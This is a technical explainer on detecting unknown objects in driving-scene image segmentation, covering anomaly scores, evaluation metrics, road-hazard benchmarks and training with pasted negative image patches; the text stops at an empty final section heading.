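# Detecting unknown objects in image segmentation by training on generated negative patches

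## Unknown objects inside a familiar image

Semantic segmentation assigns one of K known classes, such as road, car or building, to every pixel of an image. Autonomous driving, medical imaging and industrial inspection use it. The neural networks that perform it learn from images with a class label on every pixel, and the list of classes does not change after training. An object missing from the list, such as a cow on a railway line or a box that fell off a lorry, has no correct label. Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel a score, which is higher where the content belongs to none of the known classes. The terms "outlier" and "out-of-distribution region", common in the literature, usually mean the same as "anomaly".

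One way to get better scores is to paste patches of foreign content, called negatives, into ordinary training images and train the network to be uncertain there. The patches can be photographs or the output of a generative model. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues, 2021) presents NFlowJS, which takes its patches from a normalizing flow, an invertible model that learns the distribution of the training images. In *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) train a related method, DenseHybrid, on the same kind of patch. Both methods start from an ordinary segmentation network.

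### How a pixel gets its label

The network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A last, simple layer projects the vector at each location onto K numbers, the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$, one per class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j)},$$

and the pixel takes the class with the largest $p_k$, which is also the class with the largest logit. A network for Cityscapes, a widely used collection of urban driving images, chooses among 19 classes in this way.

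The K probabilities sum to one and there is no "none of these" option, so the network must assign a dog on the road to a known class. In the opening example of *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021), that class is road. This is about the worst possible error, because a car has no reason to brake for something labeled as road.

Forced labels often come with high confidence, which makes them more harmful. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced part of the problem to the architecture. Networks with the common ReLU activation compute piecewise linear functions. Far enough out in a given direction, the input stays inside a single linear piece, the gaps between logits keep growing with distance, and softmax pushes the probability of the leading class towards one. Pixel values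 are bounded, so an argument about very distant inputs does not settle how confident a network will be when it labels a dog. But when Jung and colleagues set a softmax confidence threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels in a set of road images, it also caught 45.6% of the ordinary ones. Many unknown objects had therefore received labels about as confident as those of the road and buildings around them. Newer networks still have this problem. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from a segmentation model that misses unknown obstacles in the road.

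A catch-all class may fail to detect unknown objects because it learns from whatever the annotators left out of the other classes, which need not resemble a new object. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, used the probability of the existing background class as an anomaly score. In simulated street scenes, this score ranked an anomalous pixel above an ordinary one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

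### Why a partly anomalous image is harder

Early research on detecting unfamiliar inputs dealt mostly with whole images. If a classifier for street scenes receives a photograph of a kitchen, it only has to accept or reject the image, and every part of the kitchen is evidence that the image is unfamiliar. When a familiar road scene contains one unknown object, such as a cardboard box, rejecting the whole image would be useless because the vehicle still needs to know where the road is.

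The box may also be tiny. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the anomalous regions in LostAndFound, a collection of small road hazards, fill 0.11% of the image on average. In a two-megapixel frame, that is about 2,300 pixels, or a square 48 pixels on a side. The grid of feature vectors is usually several times coarser than the image, so a small object has few vectors of its own. Each vector also draws on an area much wider than the spot it represents, and for a small box on a road, much of that area is asphalt. Distance makes the problem worse. Grcić and colleagues split the LostAndFound test images by depth and found that catching 95% of anomalous pixels by softmax confidence produced false alarms on 16.6% of ordinary pixels at 5 to 10 metres and 46.3% at 45 to 50 metres.

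Borders between known classes are a separate source of false alarms. Where road meets pavement, the network's prediction is uncertain between two known classes, so a score based on uncertainty is high along the whole kerb. Jung and colleagues removed a visible share of the false alarms, with no new training, by replacing the scores of border pixels with those of their neighbours away from the border.

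Finally, segmentation requires a decision for every pixel, not just one per image. Wrongly rejecting one image in a hundred may be tolerable, but wrongly rejecting one pixel in a hundred produces about 21,000 false alarms in every two-megapixel frame.

### Scores from the classifier's own output

The cheapest anomaly scores need nothing beyond the logits. Three are standard:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k s_k.$$

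The first score is high when no class gets much probability. The second, entropy, is high when the probability is spread over many classes, and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The third uses only the value of the largest logit, not the probabilities.

Some invented logits for three classes (road, pavement, building) bring out the difference.

| Pixel | Logits | 1 − max softmax | Entropy | −max logit |
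|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 6, 3, 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | −6 |
| Border of road and pavement | 5, 5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | −5 |
| Unknown object | 2, −1, −3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | −2 |

Each of the unknown object's logits is 4 lower than the road pixel's. Softmax cancels any constant shared by all the logits, so the first two scores are the same for these two pixels, and both scores rank the harmless border highest. The maximum logit keeps the overall level and ranks the unknown object highest. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed this score, suggest that something similar happens at real borders, where the largest logit can stay about the same while the confidence dips as one class changes to the next. They also proposed it because, when there are many similar classes, softmax divides the probability among them and makes an ordinary object appear doubtful.

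Real networks behave less neatly than the table suggests. Jung and colleagues found that the typical range of maximum logits differs between predicted classes, so an unknown object labelled "road" can have a larger maximum logit than a real train labelled "train". They correct for this by subtracting the predicted class's mean maximum logit and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training images. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) stresses a different flaw in entropy, which also rises on known content that is ambiguous.

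Two older alternatives cost more time. Dropout-based scoring runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary; Grcić and colleagues found that two passes added 45.8 milliseconds to a base time of 46.5. Image resynthesis has a generative model redraw the scene from the predicted labels and looks for places where the drawing and the photograph disagree, which took between 147 and 1,056 milliseconds per image in the same comparison. (Density scores, which measure how probable the content itself is, form a family of their own.)

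Whatever its origin, the score map has to end up in the segmentation. The usual rule is a single threshold $\delta$ for the whole dataset:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \text{unknown} & \text{if } s > \delta \\ \arg\max_k p_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The anomaly map thus overrides the class map wherever the score is high enough, and the output has K + 1 labels. The threshold $\delta$ is hard to set in practice. Shoeb and colleagues point out that calibrating it requires labelled examples of unknown objects, and few of these are usually available in deployment.

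### Measuring a detector

At a given threshold every pixel falls into one of four groups: anomalous and flagged (TP), anomalous and missed (FN), inlier and flagged (FP), inlier and left alone (TN). From the counts come

$$\text{TPR} = \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the strictest threshold that still catches 95% of the anomalous pixels:

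$$\text{FPR95} = \min_\delta \{\, \text{FPR}(\delta) : \text{TPR}(\delta) \ge 0.95 \,\}.$$

The other two common measures sweep over all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, and average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int \text{TPR} \; d\,\text{FPR}, \qquad \text{AP} = \int \text{precision} \; d\,\text{recall}.$$

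AUROC has a handy reading as the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random inlier pixel.

A detector with a low FPR95 can still have low precision when anomalous pixels are rare. Suppose a frame of 1024×2048 pixels (2,097,152) contains 4,000 anomalous pixels, and a detector has an FPR95 of 1%. At the threshold where it catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, or 3,800, it also flags 1% of the 2,093,152 inlier pixels, or about 21,000. Only about 15% of the roughly 24,700 flagged pixels are then anomalous, and the rest belong to classes the network was trained on.

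AUROC hardly reflects this. If the ROC curve runs straight from the origin to (0.01, 0.95) and then straight to (1, 1), the area is 0.97. AP for the same detector is only about 0.15, because precision is 15% at every recall up to 95%. If 90% of the anomalous pixels instead score above every inlier, and FPR95 stays at 1%, AUROC rises only from 0.970 to 0.975, while AP rises to about 0.92. This second detector can outline the object almost cleanly, whereas most of the pixels flagged by the first are false alarms.

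This happens because the false positive rate divides the 21,000 errors by two million inlier pixels, which makes them look small, whereas precision compares them with 3,800 correct detections. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the general case for using precision on such imbalanced data. They also explain that random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset but an AP equal to the share of positives, here 0.2%. An AP of 0.15 is therefore poor in absolute terms but nearly eighty times better than chance.

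Published results show the same split. On the road images that Jung and colleagues used, the maximum softmax score had an AUROC of 87.0% and an AP of 6.0%. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 92.0% and an AP of 18.8%, but its FPR95 was still 38.1%. Standardizing it by class raised AP to 27.6% and lowered FPR95 to 15.5%. The ranking of the simple scores varies between test sets. With a newer feature extractor, Shoeb and colleagues measured an AP of 60.2% for the maximum logit and 36.9% for entropy on one road test set, and 42.7% for both on another.

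The usual justification for AP, that imbalance makes it the better measure, has its critics. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both areas in the same form, averaging over thresholds $t$ drawn from the scores of the positives (here, the anomalous pixels):

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - P(\text{inlier}) \; \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s > t)}\right].$$

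The only difference between the formulas that depends on the model is that the second divides by $P(s>t)$, the share of all pixels above the threshold. In the worked example, that share is about 0.012 when FPR is 0.01, so the same false alarms subtract 0.01 under the first formula and 0.85 under the second. AP thus puts most weight on mistakes among the highest scores. McDermott and colleagues argue that whether this is desirable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, not on imbalance itself. Where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, they favour a measure that puts more weight on mistakes at low scores.

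The objection is reasonable for road scenes, because missing an obstacle can be worse than a false alarm. But it is more an argument against using AP alone than against using it at all. A vehicle that brakes for shadows is useless too, and AP is sensitive to such false alarms. FPR95 is sensitive to the anomalous pixels that are hardest to detect, because its threshold depends on them. The standard driving benchmarks report both measures, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that these benchmarks compute them only on the road and pavement, leaving out sky, buildings and vegetation.

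Both measures are computed over pixels, but a driver cares about objects. The 200 pixels missed in the worked example could be a thin rim around one large obstacle or the whole of a small one farther away. In LostAndFound, according to Grcić and colleagues, 62.5% of the anomalous pixels lie within 15 metres of the camera, so a good AP there reflects performance on near objects more than on far ones. Results also depend on how the measures are averaged. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the entire test set, which applies one threshold to every image. Hendrycks and colleagues, short of memory, computed each measure per image and took the mean, which in effect sets a new FPR95 threshold for each image. Figures from the two procedures are therefore not directly comparable.

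None of these measures looks at the final map with its K + 1 labels. The standard measure for ordinary segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), the number of correct pixels of a class divided by all pixels that carry the class in the prediction, in the ground truth or in both; mIoU is its mean over the classes. Grcić and Šegvić extend it so that errors in anomaly detection count too. They set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels on held-out data, apply the override, and compute for each known class

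$$\text{open-IoU}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k^{\text{os}} + FN_k^{\text{os}}}.$$

Here $FP_k^{\text{os}}$ includes anomalous pixels that received label k, and $FN_k^{\text{os}}$ includes pixels of class k that the override relabeled as "unknown". Open-mIoU is the mean over the K known classes only. With a perfect anomaly detector it equals the ordinary mIoU, so the gap between the two measures how much imperfect detection lowers the score.

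Segmentation accuracy drops sharply when simple scores decide what is unknown. On the simulated StreetHazards scenes, a network with an mIoU of 65.0% drops to an open-mIoU of 35.1% with the maximum softmax probability. Grcić and colleagues report 41.2% for the maximum logit on the same network. Jung and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which they chose a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalies in their road-hazard images and then applied it to ordinary Cityscapes images. The network's mIoU fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with the maximum softmax score and to 26.2% with the maximum logit, almost entirely because familiar roads, cars and buildings were marked as unknown.

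## Road-driving test sets and their limits

Unknown objects seldom appear in ordinary driving footage, so researchers have built test sets by placing objects on real roads, searching the web for photographs, and pasting or rendering objects into existing scenes. Both the method and the choice of which pixels to score affect what a high score means.

### Objects on real roads

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, placed obstacles such as a pallet and a football on streets and drove towards them with a stereo camera. The resulting dataset, LostAndFound, has 112 video sequences from 13 street settings. Every tenth frame is labelled, for a total of 2,104, of which 1,068 are for testing. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the team recorded the sequences around Stuttgart. Sources differ on how many kinds of object the dataset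 contains. Pinggera and colleagues list 37, the 2023 survey lists 42, and Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) count nine in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a later benchmark.

The original labels cover only the obstacles and a coarse outline of the road, so nobody can count false alarms on buildings or trees. The obstacles also include children and bicycles, which a network trained on Cityscapes has already learned to recognise. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) labelled the background, removed the sequences with children and bicycles, and thinned out repetitive footage. Their version, Fishyscapes LostAndFound, has 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images. Pixels that belong neither to a Cityscapes class nor to a staged object are labelled "void" and are not scored.

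Chan and colleagues also removed the known objects but kept the original road-only labels. This subset, LostAndFound-noKnown, has 1,043 images with 1,709 objects, which Shoeb and colleagues sorted into seven categories. It is less varied than its size suggests because the images come from 12 scenes and one video sequence supplies 18 nearly identical test frames.

For more variety, Chan and colleagues built two new sets of real photographs and kept the test labels private. ObstacleTrack has 327 images with 388 obstacles of 31 kinds, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Switzerland and Germany. The surfaces range from gravel and brick to cracked asphalt and wet road in low sun, and only pixels on the road are scored. Night and snowstorm scenes are in a separate set of 85 images that Chan and colleagues leave out of their main results. Shoeb and colleagues list night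 scenes among ObstacleTrack's conditions, but the seven groups of road surface that Chan and colleagues report add up to all 327 images.

AnomalyTrack consists of 100 web photographs of unstaged anomalies. The anomalies are of 26 kinds and can appear anywhere in the image. An object counts as anomalous if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, but mountains, water and street lights are labeled void. Animals are the only anomalies in 59 of the images, so the overall score depends heavily on how well a method finds animals.

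### Objects added to images

WD-Pascal is the crudest of the artificial sets. It consists of WildDash scenes with objects from Pascal VOC photographs pasted in at random positions. The WildDash collection includes driving in snow, fog and rain.

For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues pasted objects from twelve Pascal VOC classes into Cityscapes validation images, 30 for public use and 1,000 for the hidden test. Size and position are random, except that mammals are more likely to land in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. Further processing makes the objects look more like part of a Cityscapes image, but does not correct their shadows or lighting. Some images also get artificial fog everywhere except on the object, so that a method can't find the object by comparing the test image with the published original.

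A companion set, Fishyscapes Web, was designed to be updated every three months with new objects from the internet. Its pasting procedure is more careful, with softened borders, matched brightness and colour and, in a later version, motion blur. Participants submit a program instead of predictions, so the organisers can run it on images created after it was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that pasting objects into images makes the task too easy. Light falls on the object from the wrong side, its orientation looks unnatural and its edges stand out. Software for detecting manipulated photographs already uses such cues. This matters especially for methods that train on mixed-content images, because a network could learn the signs of pasting during training and then detect them in the test. Shoeb and colleagues leave Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison for this reason.

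StreetHazards avoids the marks of pasting by placing three-dimensional models in a driving simulator and re-rendering the whole scene with consistent light and orientation. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021) lists 5,125 training images, 1,031 validation images without anomalies, and 1,500 test images with objects drawn from a pool of 250. Each of the three parts uses different virtual towns. The test images also have labels for the known classes, so researchers can compute open-mIoU. Because the training images are also simulated, the set compares methods under equal conditions but doesn't show how a network trained on real streets would handle a real obstacle.

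Hendrycks and colleagues paired StreetHazards with BDD-Anomaly, a set of real images in which motorcycles, bicycles and trains are treated as unknown objects. Chan and colleagues chose not to use BDD-Anomaly because all three are known classes in Cityscapes and because they found labelling mistakes in it.

The table covers the hidden or main test part of each set with available pixel counts. The last column is the share of scored pixels that are anomalous, which is also the AP of random guessing.

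| Test set | Origin of the anomalies | Images | Scored area | Anomalous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-noKnown | Staged | 1,043 | Road | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Staged | 275 | Whole image except void | 0.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 1,000 | Whole image except void | 2.4% |
| ObstacleTrack | Staged | 327 | Road | 0.3% |
| AnomalyTrack | Found on the web | 100 | Whole image except void | 14.4% |

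An AP of 30% is therefore about twice the chance level on AnomalyTrack, but about a hundred times the chance level on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. False positive rates are also hard to compare, because they cover different shares of the image. Scored road without obstacles makes up about 15% of the image in LostAndFound-noKnown, while scored inliers make up 81% in Fishyscapes LostAndFound. In a two-megapixel frame, a 1% rate means about 3,200 falsely flagged pixels in the first set and 17,000 in the second.

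### Counting objects instead of pixels

Near objects dominate pixel measures because an object's width in pixels is its real width times the focal length, divided by its distance. The LostAndFound camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so a box 30 cm wide and high appears 69 pixels wide at 10 metres and 14 pixels wide at 50 metres. It covers about 4,760 pixels at the nearer distance and 190 at the farther one. A detector that finds the near box and misses the far one still catches 96% of the anomalous pixels, which meets the 95% requirement of FPR95.

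Chan and colleagues therefore added a measure that counts components, meaning groups of connected pixels with the same label. For each true anomaly $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all the predicted components that touch it, and $A(k)$ the pixels of all the other true anomalies. The overlap score is

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}.$$

sIoU is ordinary intersection over union (IoU), except that a prediction is not penalised for also covering a neighbouring anomaly. For example, if one predicted region covers two 100-pixel boxes and the 10 pixels between them, each box has an ordinary IoU of 100/210, or 0.48, but an sIoU of 100/110, or 0.91. This suits driving, because a driver needs to know where the obstacles are, and it matters little whether the detector separates them.

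A true anomaly counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted component counts as a false alarm (FP) if the anomalous share of its pixels is $\tau$ or less. The three counts give

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP},$$

and the reported score is the mean over $\tau = 0.25, 0.30, \dots, 0.75$.

Each object now counts once, whatever its size, but small objects are still harder to score well on. If the predicted outline is two pixels too wide on every side, the sIoU is 0.89 for the 69-pixel box and 0.60 for the 14-pixel one. The component scores are much lower than the pixel scores. The best method that Chan and colleagues tested on ObstacleTrack reached a pixel-level F1 of 79.6% at its best threshold, but a mean component F1 of 54.2%.

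### Problems with the scoring rules

Shoeb and colleagues criticise several choices in ObstacleTrack and LostAndFound-noKnown, starting with the decision to evaluate only the road area. A detector can flag shopfronts and trees without lowering its score, and an animal waiting on the verge is not part of the test. Since road is the only inlier content left, the task also becomes separating road from everything else, and a method can do well if it has learned what asphalt looks like but nothing about cars or people. In a vehicle, another network would have to find the road first, but the score leaves out that network's mistakes because the benchmark supplies the correct outline.

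Before counting components on these two sets, the default procedure also deletes every predicted region under 50 pixels. Shoeb and colleagues fear that this wastes segmentation networks' ability to find small objects and fails to penalize networks that scatter small false alarms over the road. Results that Chan and colleagues published with and without the rule suggest that the second effect is much larger. Their best method on ObstacleTrack, at $\tau = 0.5$, missed 177 obstacles either way. Without the deletion, its mean component F1 fell from 54.2% to 30.3% and its false alarms rose from 158 to 758, all of which a vehicle would have to deal with if it used the method's unfiltered output.

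The concern that the size limit discards correct detections of small obstacles also has some basis. Chan and colleagues chose the 50-pixel limit with the smallest labelled objects in mind, yet the smallest obstacle in ObstacleTrack covers 18 pixels. With the LostAndFound camera, a 10 cm cube covers fewer than 50 pixels beyond about 33 metres, so a detector that outlined it perfectly would get no credit under the default procedure. Participants may, however, submit masks made with their own methods.

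The component measure also needs a threshold on the anomaly score. The default procedure picks the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels, but no such labels are available on the road. The procedure therefore gives each method close to its best result and leaves out the difficulty of choosing a threshold in advance. It can also make a method look robust when its scores are useful only within a narrow range of thresholds. FPR95 has a similar weakness because its threshold also depends on the test labels, whereas the threshold for open-mIoU comes from held-out data.

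Shoeb and colleagues also consider the existing benchmarks saturated. On ObstacleTrack, the leading method in their survey has an AP of 95.1% and an FPR95 of 0.08%, which leaves little room to distinguish good methods. Saturation is less clear at the object level, where the best mean component F1 is 78.4%, and on LostAndFound-noKnown, where the best AP is 85.1%.

Scores may also be high because a model has trained on objects like those in the test. Grcić and colleagues warn that competition on popular benchmarks can gradually lead researchers to choose training negatives that resemble the test anomalies. COCO, a common source of negatives, contains all twelve object classes pasted into Fishyscapes Static. Hiding the labels does not prevent this, because participants can see the test images or know what kinds of object to expect. Blum and colleagues had the same concern when they designed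 a test set that changes over time, because a classifier trained to separate Cityscapes from one particular collection of objects can score well without recognising unfamiliar objects in general.

### Newer sets and generated scenes

*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADE-OoD, a test set that is not built around roads. It treats the 150 classes of ADE20k, a collection of everyday scenes, as known. Its 111 real photographs, taken indoors and outdoors, contain unknown objects such as kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets. The inlier content is as varied as a room or street, so a model of road surface does not help. But the set is small, and Galesso and colleagues deliberately chose images in which it is clear what is known and what is not, whereas a detector used in real scenes also has to score many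 borderline cases.

Other new sets focus on weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy, which covers several weather conditions and more complex road scenes but has only 468 images. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used image generation to produce a larger set of 10,230 image-mask pairs, covering 93 kinds of anomaly, six types of scene and six conditions (clear, cloudy, rain, fog, snow and night). They picked 1,200 of these pairs by hand as a test set.

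Models generate almost everything in ClimaOoD. A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, first generates a street scene from a map of class labels and a text description of the weather. A second network then proposes a box on the drivable area, sized for its distance, and a diffusion model fills the box with a named object such as a sofa or a dog. Finally, a segmentation model outlines the object to make the mask. Any mistake in this outline carries over into the test labels unless the manual selection catches it. Liu and colleagues also drew the test images from the training set and do not report removing them from it, so a network trained on all 10,230 pairs may be tested on images it was trained on.

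To check realism, the researchers compared their generated images with the real images in AnomalyTrack. Statistics based on entropy and maximum logit correlated at 0.86 and 0.87 between the two sets, which suggests that networks respond to both in broadly similar ways. The Fréchet Inception Distance between them was 175. This measure compares the features of two image collections and is zero when the features have the same mean and covariance. A distance of 175 is large, but the measure tends to come out too high with only 100 real images, as in AnomalyTrack.

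It is more useful to check whether methods rank in the same order on the set as on real images. Of the four methods that Liu and colleagues tested, RbA had the highest AP on three of four real sets, including ObstacleTrack, but the lowest on ClimaOoD. UNO had the highest AP on ClimaOoD but the lowest on ObstacleTrack. Rankings also differ among the real sets, with RbA only third on AnomalyTrack, which weakens this evidence against generated images. Four methods are too few to show how much of the difference in rankings between ClimaOoD and the real sets comes from generation and how much from the size and type of the objects.

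The weather results give more reason for doubt. In ClimaOoD, bad weather lowered AP by no more than two points for any method in any type of scene, but the effect can be far larger in real photographs. The best method of Chan and colleagues had an AP of 85.1% on the main ObstacleTrack images, 41.0% on the night scenes and 30.5% on those in snowstorms. The comparison is rough because their method is older and the real scenes differ in more than weather. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that generated rain and darkness may change how a street looks without making objects as hard to see as they are in reality.

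Generated scenes allow comparisons in situations that would be hard to stage, such as a sofa in a tunnel or a horse on a foggy motorway, and they cover many more kinds of object than the real sets. They are less suitable for estimating how often a vehicle would miss an obstacle. A network trained on generated patches may also become sensitive to the traces that image generators leave behind. It would then score well on a generated test for a reason that does not apply to real objects on the road.

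## Training on real negative images

Training a network only on street scenes does not teach it to lower its confidence on unfamiliar objects, such as a sofa. Outlier exposure teaches this by adding content from outside the known classes to the training data, along with a target output for that content. Most researchers take the content from large photograph collections such as ImageNet, COCO or ADE20k. Many add it in a short second round of training, after the network has learned the known classes.

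### Building a mixed-content image

An early version for road scenes comes from Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*. Their negatives are photographs from ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories and, for many of its images, a box drawn around the main object. They cut out the content of the box, shrink it to 5% of the driving image and paste it at a random position. The result is a mixed-content image. With a mask $m$ that is 1 at pasted pixels and 0 elsewhere, a street image $x^+$ and a patch $x^-$ padded to full size,

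$$x' = (1-m)\,x^+ + m\,x^-.$$

Pixels inside the patch count as outliers, and the rest keep their class labels. Each training batch also contains negative photographs on their own, about as many as there are street images.

These negatives are noisy. Cabs and streetcars are ImageNet categories, and road, sky and vegetation fill the background of many photographs, so some pixels labelled as outliers belong to known classes. Using only the object's bounding box removes much of this background. When Bevandić and colleagues used whole photographs, mIoU on the known classes was 43.7%, against 47.2% with boxes, though detection hardly changed. Balanced batches also help, because correctly labelled pixels of each known class then far outnumber the mislabelled ones.

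### The loss on pasted pixels

The loss on untouched pixels is still the usual $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. There are two main options for the loss on pasted pixels.

One is a second output, often called an OOD head (for "out-of-distribution"), which reads the same feature vectors as the classifier and estimates the probability $q$ that a pixel is an outlier. The total loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{inlier}} \ln p_y \; - \; \lambda \left[ \sum_{\text{inlier}} \ln (1-q) + \sum_{\text{pasted}} \ln q \right],$$

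with $\lambda = 0.2$ in the experiments of Bevandić and colleagues. At test time $q$ serves as the anomaly score. The last layer of the classifier never receives a signal from the negatives, but the features underneath do, since both outputs share them.

The alternative needs no new output. It asks the existing classifier to give all K classes the same probability on pasted pixels, through the loss

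$$L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k .$$

This loss reaches its minimum, $\ln K$, when every $p_k$ equals $1/K$, which also maximises entropy. Suppose a pasted pixel has the logits 2, −1 and −3 for road, pavement and building. The probabilities are then about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01, and the loss is 2.72, against a minimum of 1.10. The derivative with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1/K$, so a training step pushes the road logit down and the other two up. After enough steps, high entropy or a low maximum softmax probability can identify content of this kind.

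Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, used the same loss but added separate COCO photographs to the training data instead of pasting objects into it. They started with a network already trained on Cityscapes. They discarded every COCO photograph that contained a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, or that was less than 480 pixels wide or high, which left 46,751. In each of four passes through the 2,975 Cityscapes images, they added 297 of these at random. The network saw at most 1,188 negative photographs, yet detection improved on both LostAndFound and the pasted objects in Fishyscapes.

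Raising entropy on unknown objects can also raise it elsewhere, so Chan and colleagues added a filter. It uses logistic regression to classify each connected region above the entropy threshold as a real detection or a false alarm, based on the region's size, shape and average uncertainty. The new training and the filter together reduced detection errors by 52% compared with the best baseline.

### Gains in detection

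*Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2021) compares several designs on WD-Pascal, the set of WildDash scenes with animals pasted in. Its scores are averages over 50 random versions of the test set.

| Training | AP, WD-Pascal (%) | mIoU, WildDash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No negatives, maximum softmax | 5.0 | 50.6 |
| Uniform prediction on negatives | 33.8 | 47.8 |
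| Separate OOD head | 34.9 | 47.9 |
| Negatives as one extra class | 25.6 | 46.2 |
| K separate yes/no classifiers | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| Separate OOD head, no pasting | 3.5 | 46.3 |

For the designs trained with pasting, AP varied by five to seven points between versions, so the OOD head and the uniform target perform about equally well, but they make different mistakes. The uniform target produces false alarms along borders between known classes, where softmax confidence is already low. The OOD head avoids most of these but tends to flag whole images taken in unfamiliar conditions. In the 2019 experiments, the model with an OOD head lost 35% of its mIoU on overexposed images, while the model with a uniform target lost 24%.

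Without pasting (last row), the detector separated entire foreign images from street scenes with an AP of 98.9%, but was no better than plain softmax at finding an animal in a street. Bevandić and colleagues explain that a network can locate borders between known and unknown content only if its training images contain such borders. The signs of pasting in WD-Pascal may also have helped, but they can't explain the whole gain, because AP also rose on real obstacles, from 7.8% for maximum softmax to 36.9% for an OOD head on the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound.

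That gain depended on patch size. With patches fixed at 5% of the image, AP on the same obstacles was 25.4% and FPR95 was 90.0%. Drawing the size at random between 0.1% and 10% raised AP to 36.9% and lowered FPR95 to 20.0%. Even with random sizes, the OOD head did better on large obstacles than on small ones, partly because its predictions are four times coarser than the image. Maximum softmax does better on small obstacles, since it responds to the edges of an object and misses the interior. Multiplying the two scores raised AP to 45.7% but also raised FPR95 slightly, to 24.0%.

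COCO photographs already show objects in natural surroundings, so they can put known and unknown content side by side. This may be why Chan and colleagues managed without pasting. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) offers some support for this explanation. It repeated their training on selected COCO photographs and found little or no improvement over a network trained without negatives when outlier objects filled at least 80% of each photograph. Such photographs contain little context, although they may also differ from the rest of COCO in other ways.

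Shoeb and colleagues made the cleanest comparison using a recent network. They built a segmentation model on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and scored pixels by softmax entropy before and after training with COCO negatives.

| Test set | Measure | Without negatives | With COCO negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObstacleTrack | AP (%) | 42.7 | 81.5 |
| | FPR95 (%) | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| | Mean component F1 (%) | 15.0 | 38.9 |
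| LostAndFound-noKnown | AP (%) | 36.9 | 85.4 |
| | FPR95 (%) | 14.9 | 1.2 |
| | Mean component F1 (%) | 30.4 | 58.8 |

Both test sets show real obstacles on real roads, so a model that had only learned to detect pasted edges would not improve on them. Part of the gain on LostAndFound-noKnown arises because entropy is a weak starting point, but the result is still 25 points better than the maximum logit without negatives.

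Stronger methods gain less from negatives. RbA, the leading method on ObstacleTrack, uses a segmentation network that predicts whole regions instead of single pixels. Negatives raised its AP there by 7 points, from 87.9%, and reduced its FPR95 from 3.3% to almost zero, so the benefit was largest on the obstacles that had been hardest to find. Adding negatives is an easy way to improve a detector, but a good detector evidently doesn't require them. PixOOD, which uses none, had the highest AP on LostAndFound-noKnown of all the published methods that Shoeb and colleagues listed.

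### Costs on ordinary content

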